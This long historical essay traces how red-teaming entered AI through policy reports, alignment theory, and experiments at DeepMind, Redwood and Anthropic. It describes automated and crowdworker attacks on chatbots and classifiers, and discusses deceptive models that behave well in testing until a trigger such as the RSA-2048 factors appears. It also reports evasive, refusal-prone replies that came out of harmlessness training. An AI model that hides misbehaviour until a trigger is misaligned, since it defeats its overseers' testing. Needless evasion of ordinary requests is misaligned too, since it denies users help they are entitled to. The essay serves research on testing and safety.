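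By 2026 the EU had the clearest legal requirement for adversarial testing. Its AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" conduct and document such testing. The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The requirement took effect in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaches. The Act mentions red-teaming as an example of adversarial testing and leaves the choice of method largely to the developer, though Singh and colleagues describe it as mandating red-teaming.

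California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is less demanding. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how much outside evaluators took part, but the law doesn't require them to red-team their models. It relies on the same idea as the 2020 report, that companies will find it harder to neglect their precautions if they have to describe them publicly.

### Carriers of the practice

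In these documents, existential-safety researchers brought red-teaming to AI from other fields. Both reports credit computer security for the practice, and the 2018 report also credits the military. Neither contains a method that a tester could follow. In 2020, a crowdworker at Facebook would have had a better idea of what to type into a language model than someone who had read both reports.

Security specialists also attended the Oxford workshop and helped write both reports. The 2018 report covers the harms that security work traditionally deals with. The 2020 report covers a broader range, including unfairness and loss of privacy, which reflects the many fields its authors came from.

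The stated purpose of the 2020 report owes more to existential-safety research. Brundage and colleagues hoped that if AI developers could check one another's claims, they would feel less pressure to cut corners to keep up. People who feared what a carelessly built AI might do had long worried about this race between developers, which the 2018 report had ruled out of scope. A penetration tester looks for weaknesses on a client's behalf, but Brundage and colleagues also wanted red teams to reassure a developer's rivals.

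It is harder to say what would have happened without them. Microsoft set up its AI red team in the year of the first report, but nothing in its accounts suggests that the report influenced the decision. The White House would still have heard of red-teaming through DEF CON and would have needed a definition. If officials had used NIST's existing definition, which covered only imitating attackers, much of what the labs were doing by 2023 might have fallen outside it.

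The workshop may have mattered more for the labs than for the government. Amodei, Clark and Askell took part in the workshop, which singled out red-teaming as clearly worth importing, five years before Anthropic published a study of the practice. Red-teaming may have spread through the workshop from existential-safety circles to a frontier lab, but people at OpenAI and Anthropic could have learned of it in many other ways.

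## Adversarial testing by alignment researchers at DeepMind and Redwood

The guests at the Oxford workshop were thinking about criminals, propagandists and hostile states. Alignment researchers wanted adversaries for a separate reason. They feared that the model itself might fail disastrously on a rare input that ordinary testing would miss. In the first half of 2022, two groups with ties to the people who had worked out this argument published experiments in adversarial testing. One was at DeepMind and the other at Redwood Research, a small alignment non-profit in Berkeley, California.

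### Why a good average isn't enough

In February 2018, Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wrote that training pushes a model to do well on average over the examples it sees. A good average gives little assurance if a powerful system could do irreversible damage by failing once. One of Christiano's remedies was to train an adversary to search for inputs on which the model behaves catastrophically. Developers train the model on the inputs the adversary finds until it stops finding them, at which point they can hope that none are left.

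Christiano also explained why that hope might be mistaken. If finding the *N*th failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, the 20th takes 12 days and the 30th takes 34 years. But 300,000 people who each use a product for an hour also spend a total of 34 years on it, so they may soon come across some failures that the adversary never found, even if they are much worse at finding them.

He thought it neither possible nor necessary to prevent every blunder a model might make in an unfamiliar situation. He was more worried about a model that stays competent but works towards a goal nobody intended. Alignment researchers call it "inner misalignment" when a model ends up pursuing a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

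Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, worked through several cases that an adversary would have to deal with. He did the research at OpenAI, with Christiano as his mentor. In the simplest case, a model misbehaves at random with some fixed probability. Suppose it has passed *n* tests and will now face *m* uses of exactly the same kind, and that before the tests every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely. The probability that it fails at least once in use is then

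*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

A model that has passed a million tests has about a 1% chance of failing at least once in its next 10,000 uses, a 50% chance in its next million, and a 99% chance in its next hundred million. Someone with good reason to expect a low failure rate could be more optimistic. But testing is less reassuring for a popular chatbot, which is used far more often than it is tested.

The harder case is a deceptive model, which behaves well in training because its developers would otherwise change it, and which looks for signs that training is over. Hubinger borrows an example from Christiano about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody had found. A deceptive model could wait to misbehave until those factors appear in its input. The model can check for them with a single multiplication, but a tester would have to factor the number to trigger the bad behaviour.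 The model would pass every test, and then misbehave some time after a mathematician published the factors. A simpler model could look for a date later than any in its training data.

Christiano's way around this was to relax the adversary's job. Instead of writing the dangerous input, the adversary only describes it, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. An overseer then estimates two probabilities and multiplies them:

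P(the situation arises) × P(the model misbehaves, given that it arises)

If the situation has a 1% chance of arising and the model has a 50% chance of misbehaving in it, the risk is 0.5%, and training penalises the model accordingly. The second probability is hard to estimate because nobody can write the input needed to test the model, so the overseer has to predict its behaviour from its internal workings. In 2019, researchers had no tools that could do this reliably.

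These ideas supplied a reason for red-teaming that the security tradition lacked, though they didn't tell testers what to type. The adversary represented bad luck or the model's own intentions, rather than an intruder. By 2021 Christiano was also arguing that leading labs should have large departments that tried very hard to find inputs on which a powerful model would deliberately cause harm. He thought teams of 20 or more were realistic within ten years, and he wanted labs to start early so that they would have years of practice before models became dangerous.

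### One model questions another

At DeepMind, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated adversarial testing by using one language model to test another, in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They started from a more mundane problem than Christiano did. They open with Microsoft's remark about the "critical oversight" that let users corrupt its chatbot Tay, and argue that developers will keep missing such problems as long as people must write every test by hand, because people are expensive and think of only so many questions.

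In their system, a "red" model wrote a question, a chatbot answered it, and a classifier judged whether the answer was offensive. The red model and the chatbot were both Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers gave the chatbot a hand-written introduction on how to behave in conversation. The classifier was a much smaller version of Gopher, which they trained on BAD, Facebook's collection of conversations in which crowdworkers goaded chatbots.

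Perez and colleagues compared four ways of getting questions out of the red model:

1. Zero-shot generation. They gave Gopher the words "List of questions to ask someone", followed by the number 1, and let it continue. They repeated this until they had 500,000 different questions.
2. Few-shot generation. They put five of those questions into the list as examples, chosen at random but with a strong preference for ones that had worked. The weight of each question was *e*¹⁰ʳ, where *r* is the probability, according to the classifier, that the chatbot's answer was offensive. A question with an *r* of 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one with an *r* of 0.1.
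3. Supervised learning. They trained Gopher further on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive answers.
4. Reinforcement learning. They took the model from the supervised stage and rewarded it for each new question by −log(1 − *r*), which grows without limit as the classifier becomes certain that the answer is offensive.

The zero-shot questions, none of them written by a person, drew offensive answers 3.7% of the time, or 18,444 in total. Few-shot generation drew them more often, with about the same variety of questions. Supervised learning drew them about as often as few-shot generation, but its questions were less varied.

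With reinforcement learning, more than 40% of the red model's questions drew objectionable replies, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The chatbot tended to give such replies when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, so the training rewarded the red model for repeating that question. The attack works, but a developer who reads a thousand of these questions learns mostly about one weakness.

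To control this, Perez and colleagues penalised the red model for drifting away from the way it wrote before reinforcement learning. The model minimised

(1 − α) × (reinforcement-learning loss) + α × (drift)

where drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The result with all the invisibility came from an α of 0.3. At 0.4 the questions were about as varied, and about as good at provoking the chatbot, as the ones Facebook's crowdworkers had written. No setting was best at both. A developer who wants to know how many different things are wrong with a chatbot needs variety, while one who wants to know how it will stand up to a determined attacker needs difficult questions.

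About 36% of the crowdworkers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the red model's questions from reinforcement learning and 2.3% of its zero-shot ones. So the red model was better at finding inoffensive questions that get offensive answers. Of the 100 phrases most likely to make one of Gopher's answers offensive, 37 didn't appear in BAD. Some of that must be because the bots in BAD were Facebook's and tended to use different offensive phrases.

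All these counts come from the classifier. Perez and colleagues say that classifiers of harmful text are often inaccurate or biased, and suggest using an unreliable one only to select examples for people to check. Reinforcement learning could make the problem worse, because it rewards the red model as much for eliciting a harmless reply that the classifier wrongly flags as for eliciting a real insult.

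### Leaks, phone numbers and gnomes

Once the researchers could generate questions with little effort, they could look for other harms by changing the prompt or the test applied to the answers. They went back to the 500,000 zero-shot questions, searched the answers for any run of 13 words that also occurred in Gopher's training data, and found 1,709 leaks. In 821 of these, the passage appeared in the training data only once, so a model can recite text that isn't repeated in its training data. Sometimes the chatbot presented the copied words as its own, as when it gave a blogger's list of favourite books.

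They then had the red model write 100,000 questions asking for a phone number. The chatbot gave a number in 3,206 of its answers. It gave a hospital's number as its own, and gave the US suicide hotline's number in the wrong context. A similar test for home addresses produced only one, on "main street", which was apparently made up.

To test for bias, Perez and colleagues had Gopher write a list of groups and a set of questions with a blank for the group's name, so that testers didn't have to guess in advance which groups the chatbot would treat badly. Someone still had to read the list, which included gnomes and people who like brunch. The chatbot was more offensive about white men than about Jains or Sufi Muslims. Perez and colleagues attributed this to its introductory prompt, which seemed to make it favour minorities whose values matched its instructions.

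Finally, they let the two models talk for up to 16 turns. When the red model tried to provoke the chatbot, the chatbot became more offensive as the conversation went on, and one offensive answer made another more likely. Xu and colleagues had already recommended long conversations to Facebook's human testers for much the same reason.

### What DeepMind wanted it for

The paper describes its wider purpose in practical terms similar to those of security work. An outside attacker needs to succeed only once, can try harms the company never considered, and can also use language models. The company, however, can start before attackers do, run as many tests as its computers allow, and check answers against the training data. Perez and colleagues call the repair work "blue teaming", the security profession's word for defence, but introduce "red teaming" without giving a source.

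The evidence for a longer-term motive is in the post that announced the work on DeepMind's website on February 7, 2022. Perez and colleagues say there that they had concentrated on harms that current models cause, and that the approach could later help to discover "hypothesized harms from advanced machine learning systems". Their first example is inner misalignment. This one sentence is by itself weak evidence that fear of misaligned AI drove the project, since the paper's own discussion doesn't mention the subject. Somebody could have added the sentence at the end as a remark about future uses.

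The researchers' backgrounds make this more convincing. Geoffrey Irving, who supervised the research, had worked with Christiano, Dario Amodei and Daniel Ziegler on a 2019 paper about training language models from human preferences. Ziegler later led Redwood's experiment. Ethan Perez, the lead researcher, and his colleagues cite the 2019 paper, among other sources, for the penalty on drift. Perez also thanks Open Philanthropy, then a major funder of work on existential risk from AI, for a fellowship.

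Even so, the method couldn't have found the failures Hubinger worried about most. A classifier for rude replies won't detect a model that behaves well until the right moment to misbehave, and a red model that writes ordinary questions is no more likely than a human tester to produce the factors of RSA-2048.

DeepMind also kept using human testers. In September 2022 it described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF to follow 23 rules, such as not making threats or pretending to be human. The researchers asked participants to talk Sparrow into breaking a particular rule, and used the results in training. After that training, participants still succeeded 8% of the time. Alignment and AI ethics researchers at the company were by then working on the same red-teaming exercise. Sparrow's team included Irving and two more of Perez's co-authors, Amelia Glaese and Nat McAleese, as well as Laura Weidinger,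 the lead author of DeepMind's taxonomy of harms.

### Stories without injuries

Redwood started from the theory, with a project that Christiano proposed. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) asked whether adversarial training could make a model's failures so rare that nobody could find one. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), an episode of the alignment research podcast AXRP, Ziegler followed Christiano in dividing alignment into two problems: judging whether a model's actions are good when that is hard to tell, and preventing catastrophes. He placed the experiment under the second.

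Redwood's researchers needed a harmless stand-in for a catastrophic failure, and they chose physical injury in fiction. The system was given three sentences of a story and had to write a fourth without injuring any character. In the first version of their paper, from May 2022, Ziegler and colleagues call the choice arbitrary. They wanted a rule that ordinary people could apply and that a small model could mostly follow. That version also gives a fuller account of the worry behind the project, including the possibility that training might never catch a model's misbehavior because it happened very rarely or only when the model detected signs of real use.

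The system had a generator trained on fan fiction and a classifier that estimated how likely a sentence was to introduce an injury. The generator kept proposing sentences until the classifier accepted one. All the attacks targeted the classifier.

Contractors began by writing stories and continuations by hand. They could submit an example if they thought it contained an injury but the classifier put the probability of one below 5%. Redwood collected 1,492 of these for training and used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to paraphrase them into another 12,514. It then built a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed replacements in order of how much each would lower the score. Contractors made 4,904 training examples with the tool. After each kind of attack, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything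 collected so far.

The best evidence that this helped is how long contractors took to find an input that fooled the classifier. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Original classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to beat the classifier, but the tool erased most of that gain. A contractor with the tool needed only six minutes longer to beat the improved classifier than an unaided one had needed to beat the original. The successful attacks became milder, however. One that fooled the original classifier made it clear that a character had lost a hand. One of the worst that got past the final classifier described a dead woman finding her father in the afterlife, which implies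 that he had died too.

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. Ziegler and colleagues tested the classifiers on about 100,000 new examples, of which 2,447 contained an injury, and every classifier missed two or three. The original classifier already missed so few because they had set it to reject anything it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. That threshold also rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations, but the generator could write replacements, and readers didn't find the results noticeably worse.

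Counts of two and three misses are too small to support a comparison, and larger samples soon become impractical. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million examples with no failures, and in Redwood's case people had to label each one. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* later proposed a way around this problem, similar to Hubinger's. The method treats a red team as a process for producing inputs, and is meant to estimate how likely that process is to produce a catastrophic one, even if it never has.

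### Redwood's second thoughts

In September 2022, four months after the paper first appeared, Ziegler's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* said that the team "fell well short" of its target and that its original announcement had been too positive. After publication, a colleague had spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier put the chance of injury at 0.10%.

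Ziegler thought the contractors' incentives were partly to blame. Redwood had told them to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases, and the classifier was trained on few blatant ones. Many also found a trick and repeated it. Redwood updated the classifier only once while they were using the tool, so the trick kept working. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. In that case it would flag odd-looking text more often but be no better at detecting injuries elsewhere.

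His most serious criticism was of the task. The small classifier usually failed because it hadn't understood that somebody was hurt. A bigger model would have understood more, but the researchers would have learned little about alignment from its better score. Alignment researchers worry about catastrophic actions that require skill, such as breaking into a data centre and feeding its operators false readings. A model can avoid these by not attempting them. So Redwood had mostly been studying blunders, the kind of failure Christiano had set aside in 2018. Christiano had noticed the mismatch when he endorsed the project, and guessed that it made the work perhaps half as useful.

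Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, is harsher about the project, calling it "quite unimpactful" in a long discussion with Greenblatt on *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. He attributes the overconfident tone of the announcement partly to competition with Anthropic for staff. He also asked Perez, who had since moved to Anthropic, whether the paper had helped with the company's constitutional classifiers, which screen what users ask Claude and what it answers. Perez said it had little or no influence.

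That is striking because the two projects are similar enough to suggest that one led to the other. In both, researchers trained a classifier to block dangerous text, paid people to get past it, and tried to make it stronger. The account is only one person's recollection about one project, and people at the labs knew of Redwood's work. Perez, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, and Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, all read a draft of the paper. But that doesn't show that they used the work, and DeepMind had published its automated red-teaming three months before Redwood published any results.

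### Facebook's method and a different worry

In these two experiments, the motive and the method have different origins. It is clear from Redwood's paper that its motive came from existential-safety research. But Ziegler and colleagues describe their approach as "most similar" to that of Dinan and colleagues in Facebook's 2019 study. Both use the same loop of attack and retraining, in which a contractor sees how the classifier rated an attempt and tries again. Redwood added the paraphrases and the word-replacement tool, and its researchers cite earlier language-processing work for parts of these additions.

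DeepMind drew just as directly on Facebook's work, training its classifier on Facebook's conversations and using the crowdworkers' questions as the standard to beat. Perez also thanks Douwe Kiela for conversations and feedback. Kiela had worked on *Adversarial NLI* with Emily Dinan and Jason Weston, and on the Dynabench platform.

Automation seems more likely to have been a contribution of alignment researchers. A red model that earns rewards for provoking bad answers is very close to the trained adversary that Christiano described in 2018. But in a 2021 study that Perez and colleagues cite, Max Bartolo and others had already trained a model to write adversarial questions for a reading-comprehension system, using about 50,000 human examples. DeepMind's advance was to do without the examples, which a model as large as Gopher made possible. Redwood was more committed to the theory, but its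 attempt to train a language model as an attacker failed.

The harms DeepMind looked for came from outside Christiano's and Hubinger's work. Insults were a concern at Facebook, and group bias was a standard subject in AI ethics. The search for leaked training data followed work by Nicholas Carlini and others, much of it published at security conferences. Ariel Herbert-Voss, who later became OpenAI's first AI red-teamer, co-wrote one of those papers. Redwood looked for descriptions of injuries in fan fiction, which didn't belong to any tradition of studying harms because they don't threaten anyone.

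Labs therefore probably didn't need the theory of rare catastrophic failures to start automated red-teaming. DeepMind had a chatbot that insulted people and recited its training data, and wanted to know how often it did so before releasing anything like it. The theory probably had more influence on who chose to work on the problem, because a researcher in 2022 who cared about misaligned AI could regard work on offensive chatbots as practice for preventing more serious failures.

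Automated attackers have since become more persistent. Most of DeepMind's questions in 2022 were single attempts, and the red model could not retry a conversation, whereas the attacker Anthropic used on Claude Fable 5.1 in 2026 could rewind and try again.

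## Anthropic's crowdworker study of 2022

Anthropic had been paying people to attack its chatbots by hand for about three months when DeepMind announced its automated attacker in February 2022. The attacks continued until June, and in August Anthropic published the instructions, pay rates, statistical methods and 38,961 attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) also described what they had been unsure about, including whether to release the data. This is the best documented of the early exercises, so it offers more evidence than usual about where a lab's red-teaming came from.

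### Picking the worse reply

Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and told them to "make the AI behave badly". Before each conversation, the worker briefly described the planned attack. Anthropic suggested a few topics and asked workers to be creative, keep each attack to a single subject and avoid obvious profanity. Most conversations lasted one to four exchanges. After each of the worker's messages, the assistant gave two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one and continued from it. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations.

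Anthropic's crowdworkers only had to say which of two replies was worse, whereas Facebook's had marked each reply as safe or unsafe. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately gave their workers no definition of "harmful".

Showing two replies also sped up the search, because a language model generates text partly at random, so one reply may be harmful when the other is not. If each reply had an independent 5% chance of being harmful, a worker who saw one reply per exchange would have a 19% chance of getting at least one harmful reply over four exchanges (1 − 0.95⁴), and a worker who saw two would have a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸).

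### From bad replies to a safer assistant

Anthropic used the workers' choices to train a preference model, a second language model that reads a conversation and gives the assistant's latest reply a score. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain how the scores work. If two replies score *a* and *b*, the estimated probability that a person would prefer the first is

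1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* − *b*))

Two replies with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and a reply that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. For the red-team data, Anthropic treated the reply the worker had passed over as the better one. The trained preference model could then score replies that no person had read.

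An assistant can avoid all harm by refusing every request, so other crowdworkers asked the models for ordinary help and picked the more helpful reply. Bai and colleagues found that a preference model trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance at judging the other. They therefore trained on a mixture of the two.

Ganguli and colleagues compared four kinds of assistant, each in versions with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. Workers didn't know which one they were attacking.

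| Assistant | How Anthropic made it | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A language model that had seen one sample conversation | 5,152 |
| Prompted | The same model, with 14 sample conversations featuring a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 21,957 |
| Rejection sampling | The prompted model wrote 16 replies and the preference model picked the two least harmful | 3,981 |
| RLHF | The prompted model, after further training to write replies that the preference model scored highly | 7,871 |

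The prompted assistant has by far the most attacks because Anthropic used the 17,739 on its largest version to train the preference model.

Rejection sampling is crude but powerful. If 80% of the model's replies to a hostile question are harmful, someone who sees two random replies has a 96% chance of getting at least one harmful one. If a perfect preference model picks the best two of 16 independent replies, the chance falls to 14%, because at least 15 of the 16 have to be harmful. But the model has to write 16 replies every time, whereas RLHF moves most of the computation into training.

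### Which assistants held out

Workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. Rejection sampling was the hardest defence to beat. The prompted assistant was no harder to attack than the plain one, which surprised the researchers because its prompt had reduced toxicity in their earlier tests. They suspected that the fixed prompts in those tests, from *RealToxicityPrompts*, were less hostile than attacks by a person who can change tactics.

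The study's best-known result is that RLHF assistants became harder to attack as they got bigger, while the other three kinds showed no such trend. This result appears when the preference model scores the assistants' worst replies, but the workers' own ratings of success show no clear trend with size for any kind of assistant.

The preference model's scores are biased toward the RLHF assistants, because Anthropic had trained those assistants to score well on it. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they expected the assistants to score well by design. Bai and colleagues had already examined the problem by training two preference models on separate halves of their data and using only one to train an assistant. After about 150,000 training samples, the preference model used in training began to score the assistant higher than the other did. Larger preference models were more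 robust, so the trend may well be real, but the workers' ratings would have been more independent evidence for it.

Models that used rejection sampling often did well by giving evasive replies. Bai and colleagues traced a similar problem in RLHF to the way they collected the data. Workers always continued from the worse reply, so the conversations got steadily worse. The data therefore contained few examples of someone handling a harmful request well, as a "hostage negotiator" would, and the model mostly learned what to avoid. When asked who the most beautiful person was, one of their assistants replied that it was just an AI with no opinion on such matters. To train a harmless assistant, they recommended having workers pick the better reply instead. For *Constitutional AI*, published in December 2022, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful replies to evasive ones.

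The attackers varied widely in skill and effort, and about 50 of them made 80% of the attacks. Some got through the paid tasks quickly by reusing a template that asked for an insulting term starting with a given letter, changing the target group each time. Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for differences between workers and got much the same results.

The researchers also found a small cluster of attacks that sought misinformation by subtle means, another about cruelty to animals, and 916 attempts to extract personal information. The models made up some of the addresses they gave. Discrimination and hate speech were among the most common subjects, but attacks that asked for help with lying or cheating succeeded at a higher rate.

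### Raters who couldn't agree

To check the workers' ratings, Ganguli and colleagues had three other people read each of 1,000 conversations, half with the largest prompted assistant and half with the largest RLHF one. They then calculated Fleiss's kappa, which measures how far a group of raters agrees beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the share of pairs of ratings that match. *P*ₑ is the share that would match if everyone rated at random but used each rating as often as the group did. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

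On the scale from 0 to 4, agreement among the three reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32 by Fleiss's kappa. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted 3 and 4 as a success and anything lower as a failure. Some of that rise is expected, because Fleiss's kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as no closer than a 0 and a 4. If raters called 35% of attacks successful, two of them would agree by chance 54.5% of the time (0.35² + 0.65²), and a kappa of 0.49 would mean that they agreed on whether an attack had succeeded about 77% of the time.

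Ganguli and colleagues call this "poor to fair" agreement and say it is consistent with what Xu and colleagues had found at Facebook. Anthropic's researchers also often disagreed with the workers. Bai and colleagues compared the two groups' choices on about 320 pairs of replies and found that they matched 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. So the preference model learned the preferences of a particular group of crowdworkers.

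Four years later, what counts as a successful attack is clearer but not settled. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left it to the program that did the judging. Only 13 of the 76 used human annotators.

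Wan and colleagues then ran eight automatic evaluators from these papers on the same replies from two of Meta's Llama models. For one attack method, the evaluators' estimates of the success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One evaluator rated the older model more vulnerable and another the newer one, while the human labels showed little difference. The second evaluator's error came partly from flagging refusals, apparently because they mentioned bombs.

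The evaluators agreed unanimously on 928 of the 1,040 replies. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 that the human annotator had labelled as successful attacks. Most attacks in this test failed, and almost any evaluator can recognise a flat refusal, so the high overall agreement is weak evidence that the evaluators can identify successful attacks.

The best automatic judge, a language model with written criteria, reached a kappa of 0.81 against the human labels. That is encouraging for automation, but the paper's first author did all the human labeling, so the experiment can't show whether people agree with each other more than Anthropic's reviewers did in 2022.

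In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue that many comparisons of success rates are "apples-to-oranges". Two figures from 2022 illustrate the problem. Anthropic's workers reported success in about 35% of attacks, and DeepMind's simplest automated method got offensive answers to 3.7% of its questions. These figures don't show that people were nine times as effective as the automated method, because the models, the definitions of success and the judges all differed.

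### The paper's acknowledged sources

Ganguli and colleagues say their approach was most similar to Facebook's Bot-Adversarial Dialogue work and Google's LaMDA, and that adversarial testing in NLP had "heavily inspired" it. They cite Jia and Liang's work on distracting sentences, *Adversarial NLI* and Dynabench. They also cite Facebook's publication of its attacks as a precedent for publishing their own. LaMDA can't have shaped the original design, because Google described it two months after Anthropic began collecting data, but Facebook's papers were available in time.

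Anthropic's paper cites four works for the term "red teaming". Two report experiments: DeepMind's automated attacks and Facebook's 2019 study, which didn't use the term. The other two are *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, the 2020 report on verifiable claims, and *Filling Gaps in Trustworthy Development of AI*, a 2021 article in *Science* which all five of that report's lead authors co-wrote. None of the four is a manual from computer security or the armed forces, so anything Anthropic took from the security tradition seems to have come second-hand.

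The study's definition of red-teaming includes changing the model afterwards so that it stops giving the harmful replies the attacks exposed. This is closer to Facebook's practice, which also included fixing the flaws, than to the 2020 report's definition, which covers only finding them.

Ethan Perez had moved from DeepMind to Anthropic by then, and the paper credits Perez and Sam Bowman with significant contributions to its framing. Perez does not appear to have brought the term with him, because Anthropic was already using it, and collecting the data, before DeepMind published its experiment. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues) mentioned "red-teaming the model against harmfulness" in December 2021, two months before DeepMind's paper appeared.

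One part of the method, having people choose between two replies, did come from alignment research. For this, Ganguli and colleagues cite a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences by Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and others. Alignment researchers had shown how to turn such comparisons into a training signal, and Anthropic combined this with Facebook's earlier method of getting people to attack a chatbot over a long conversation.

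Reviewers could give each conversation up to two of 20 tags, such as "Hate speech & offensive language" or "Bullying & harassment". The researchers again used outside sources for the list, including Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy of harms, another taxonomy from OpenAI, and the content rules of online platforms. They also drew on their own reading of the 100 most harmful conversations. Reviewers often resorted to "Other", so the list still missed a good deal.

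### Advice from trust and safety

Ganguli and colleagues used their professional contacts to find and interview people who had worked in trust and safety at major technology companies. These interviews are direct evidence of contact between that profession and a frontier lab. But the interviewees mostly advised on how to protect people who read upsetting material all day, and much less on how to attack a model.

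Anthropic followed much of this advice. Workers got specific warnings about what they might see and could avoid any subject they found distressing. The instructions encouraged them to take breaks, go for a walk or make a cup of tea. Reviewers, who had to read other people's attacks, could preview a conversation and skip it. They also shared a chat channel with the researchers, because the interviewees had stressed social support. The research Anthropic consulted included a study of whether playing *Tetris* can reduce flashbacks after a trauma.

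The reviewers seem to have coped well. On a scale from 0 to 4, their average rating was 0.31 for feeling upset and 1.73 for feeling attentive, and one called the tasks "so fun". These averages come from only 49 responses by 15 people, and the survey was optional, so anyone who hated the work may not have answered.

The interviewees also advised paying for time instead of setting quotas. Anthropic paid the reviewers for their time, at least $20 an hour, but it paid most of the attackers by the set. Paying by the set rewards workers for reusing a template, so following the advice for attackers too might have improved the data as well as the working conditions.

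Part of this study therefore came from trust and safety, which supplied the precautions and, through the platforms' rules, some of the categories of harm. Ganguli and colleagues credit language researchers with the method of attack.

### A lab worried about catastrophe

This account may understate the role of existential-safety researchers, because it doesn't explain why Anthropic ran the study. Anthropic had no chatbot on the market, so it was under less pressure than Facebook or Google to find its chatbot's embarrassing answers. According to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The study was still expensive. Ganguli and colleagues put the cost of the crowdworkers at $60,000 or more, and the full cost, including engineers and computing, at ten times that or more.

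Anthropic's researchers had stated a larger motive by 2021, when Askell and colleagues wrote that failures to control AI could produce "truly devastating results" if future systems were more powerful and more widely used. They planned to make present-day models helpful, honest and harmless first, then to "adversarially validate" the result and study how it changed as models grew. Ganguli and colleagues later did roughly this with three sizes of model.

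Bai and colleagues wrote in April 2022 that they had dealt only with a model's average behaviour. A clear next step, they said, was to eliminate bad behaviour "even in the worst case", perhaps with methods like DeepMind's automated attacks. This is Christiano's argument about rare disasters, and he commented on a draft of the paper. Bai and colleagues also wanted a baseline for work on "more speculative failure modes".

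These statements carry more weight than the ones in *Core views*, which Anthropic published in the month it launched Claude, when it had a commercial reason to look careful. *Core views* is more explicit, though, and names two routes to catastrophe: AI systems that strategically pursue dangerous goals, and systems that make innocent mistakes when the stakes are high. The worry has lasted. Evan Hubinger wrote about relaxed adversarial training in 2019 and now leads alignment science at Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

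The study and the earlier reports also had people in common. Jack Clark and Amanda Askell, who helped design and run the crowdworker study, had co-written *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which had 59 authors. They had also attended the 2017 Oxford workshop, as had Dario Amodei, another of the study's authors. Gretchen Krueger, one of the 2020 report's lead authors, commented on a draft of the study, as did Percy Liang, co-inventor of the distracting sentences.

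Clark and Askell were two of 59 authors and may not have written the pages on red-teaming. The study's policy recommendations, which Clark designed with Ganguli and Liane Lovitt, are better evidence. The recommendations describe the problem of Anthropic having to make its decisions "in isolation" and propose a community that would agree on who should red-team, how to protect them and what counts as success. This closely resembles the shared profession that Brundage and colleagues had proposed in 2020. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a policy memo from September 2022, repeats the proposal and urges all developers to red-team regularly to find problems before the public does.

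Anthropic has never treated the study purely as work on catastrophic risk. The datasheet for the attacks, which follows a template by Timnit Gebru and others, names the Societal Impacts and Alignment groups as creators. *Core views* describes the study under societal impacts, although it also lists red-teaming in general as part of alignment science. Deep Ganguli, who led the study with Lovitt, came from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), where he had been director of research programmes, rather than from security or alignment research. Stanford HAI's *Deep Ganguli* lists his interests as interpretability, fairness, transparency and societal impacts.

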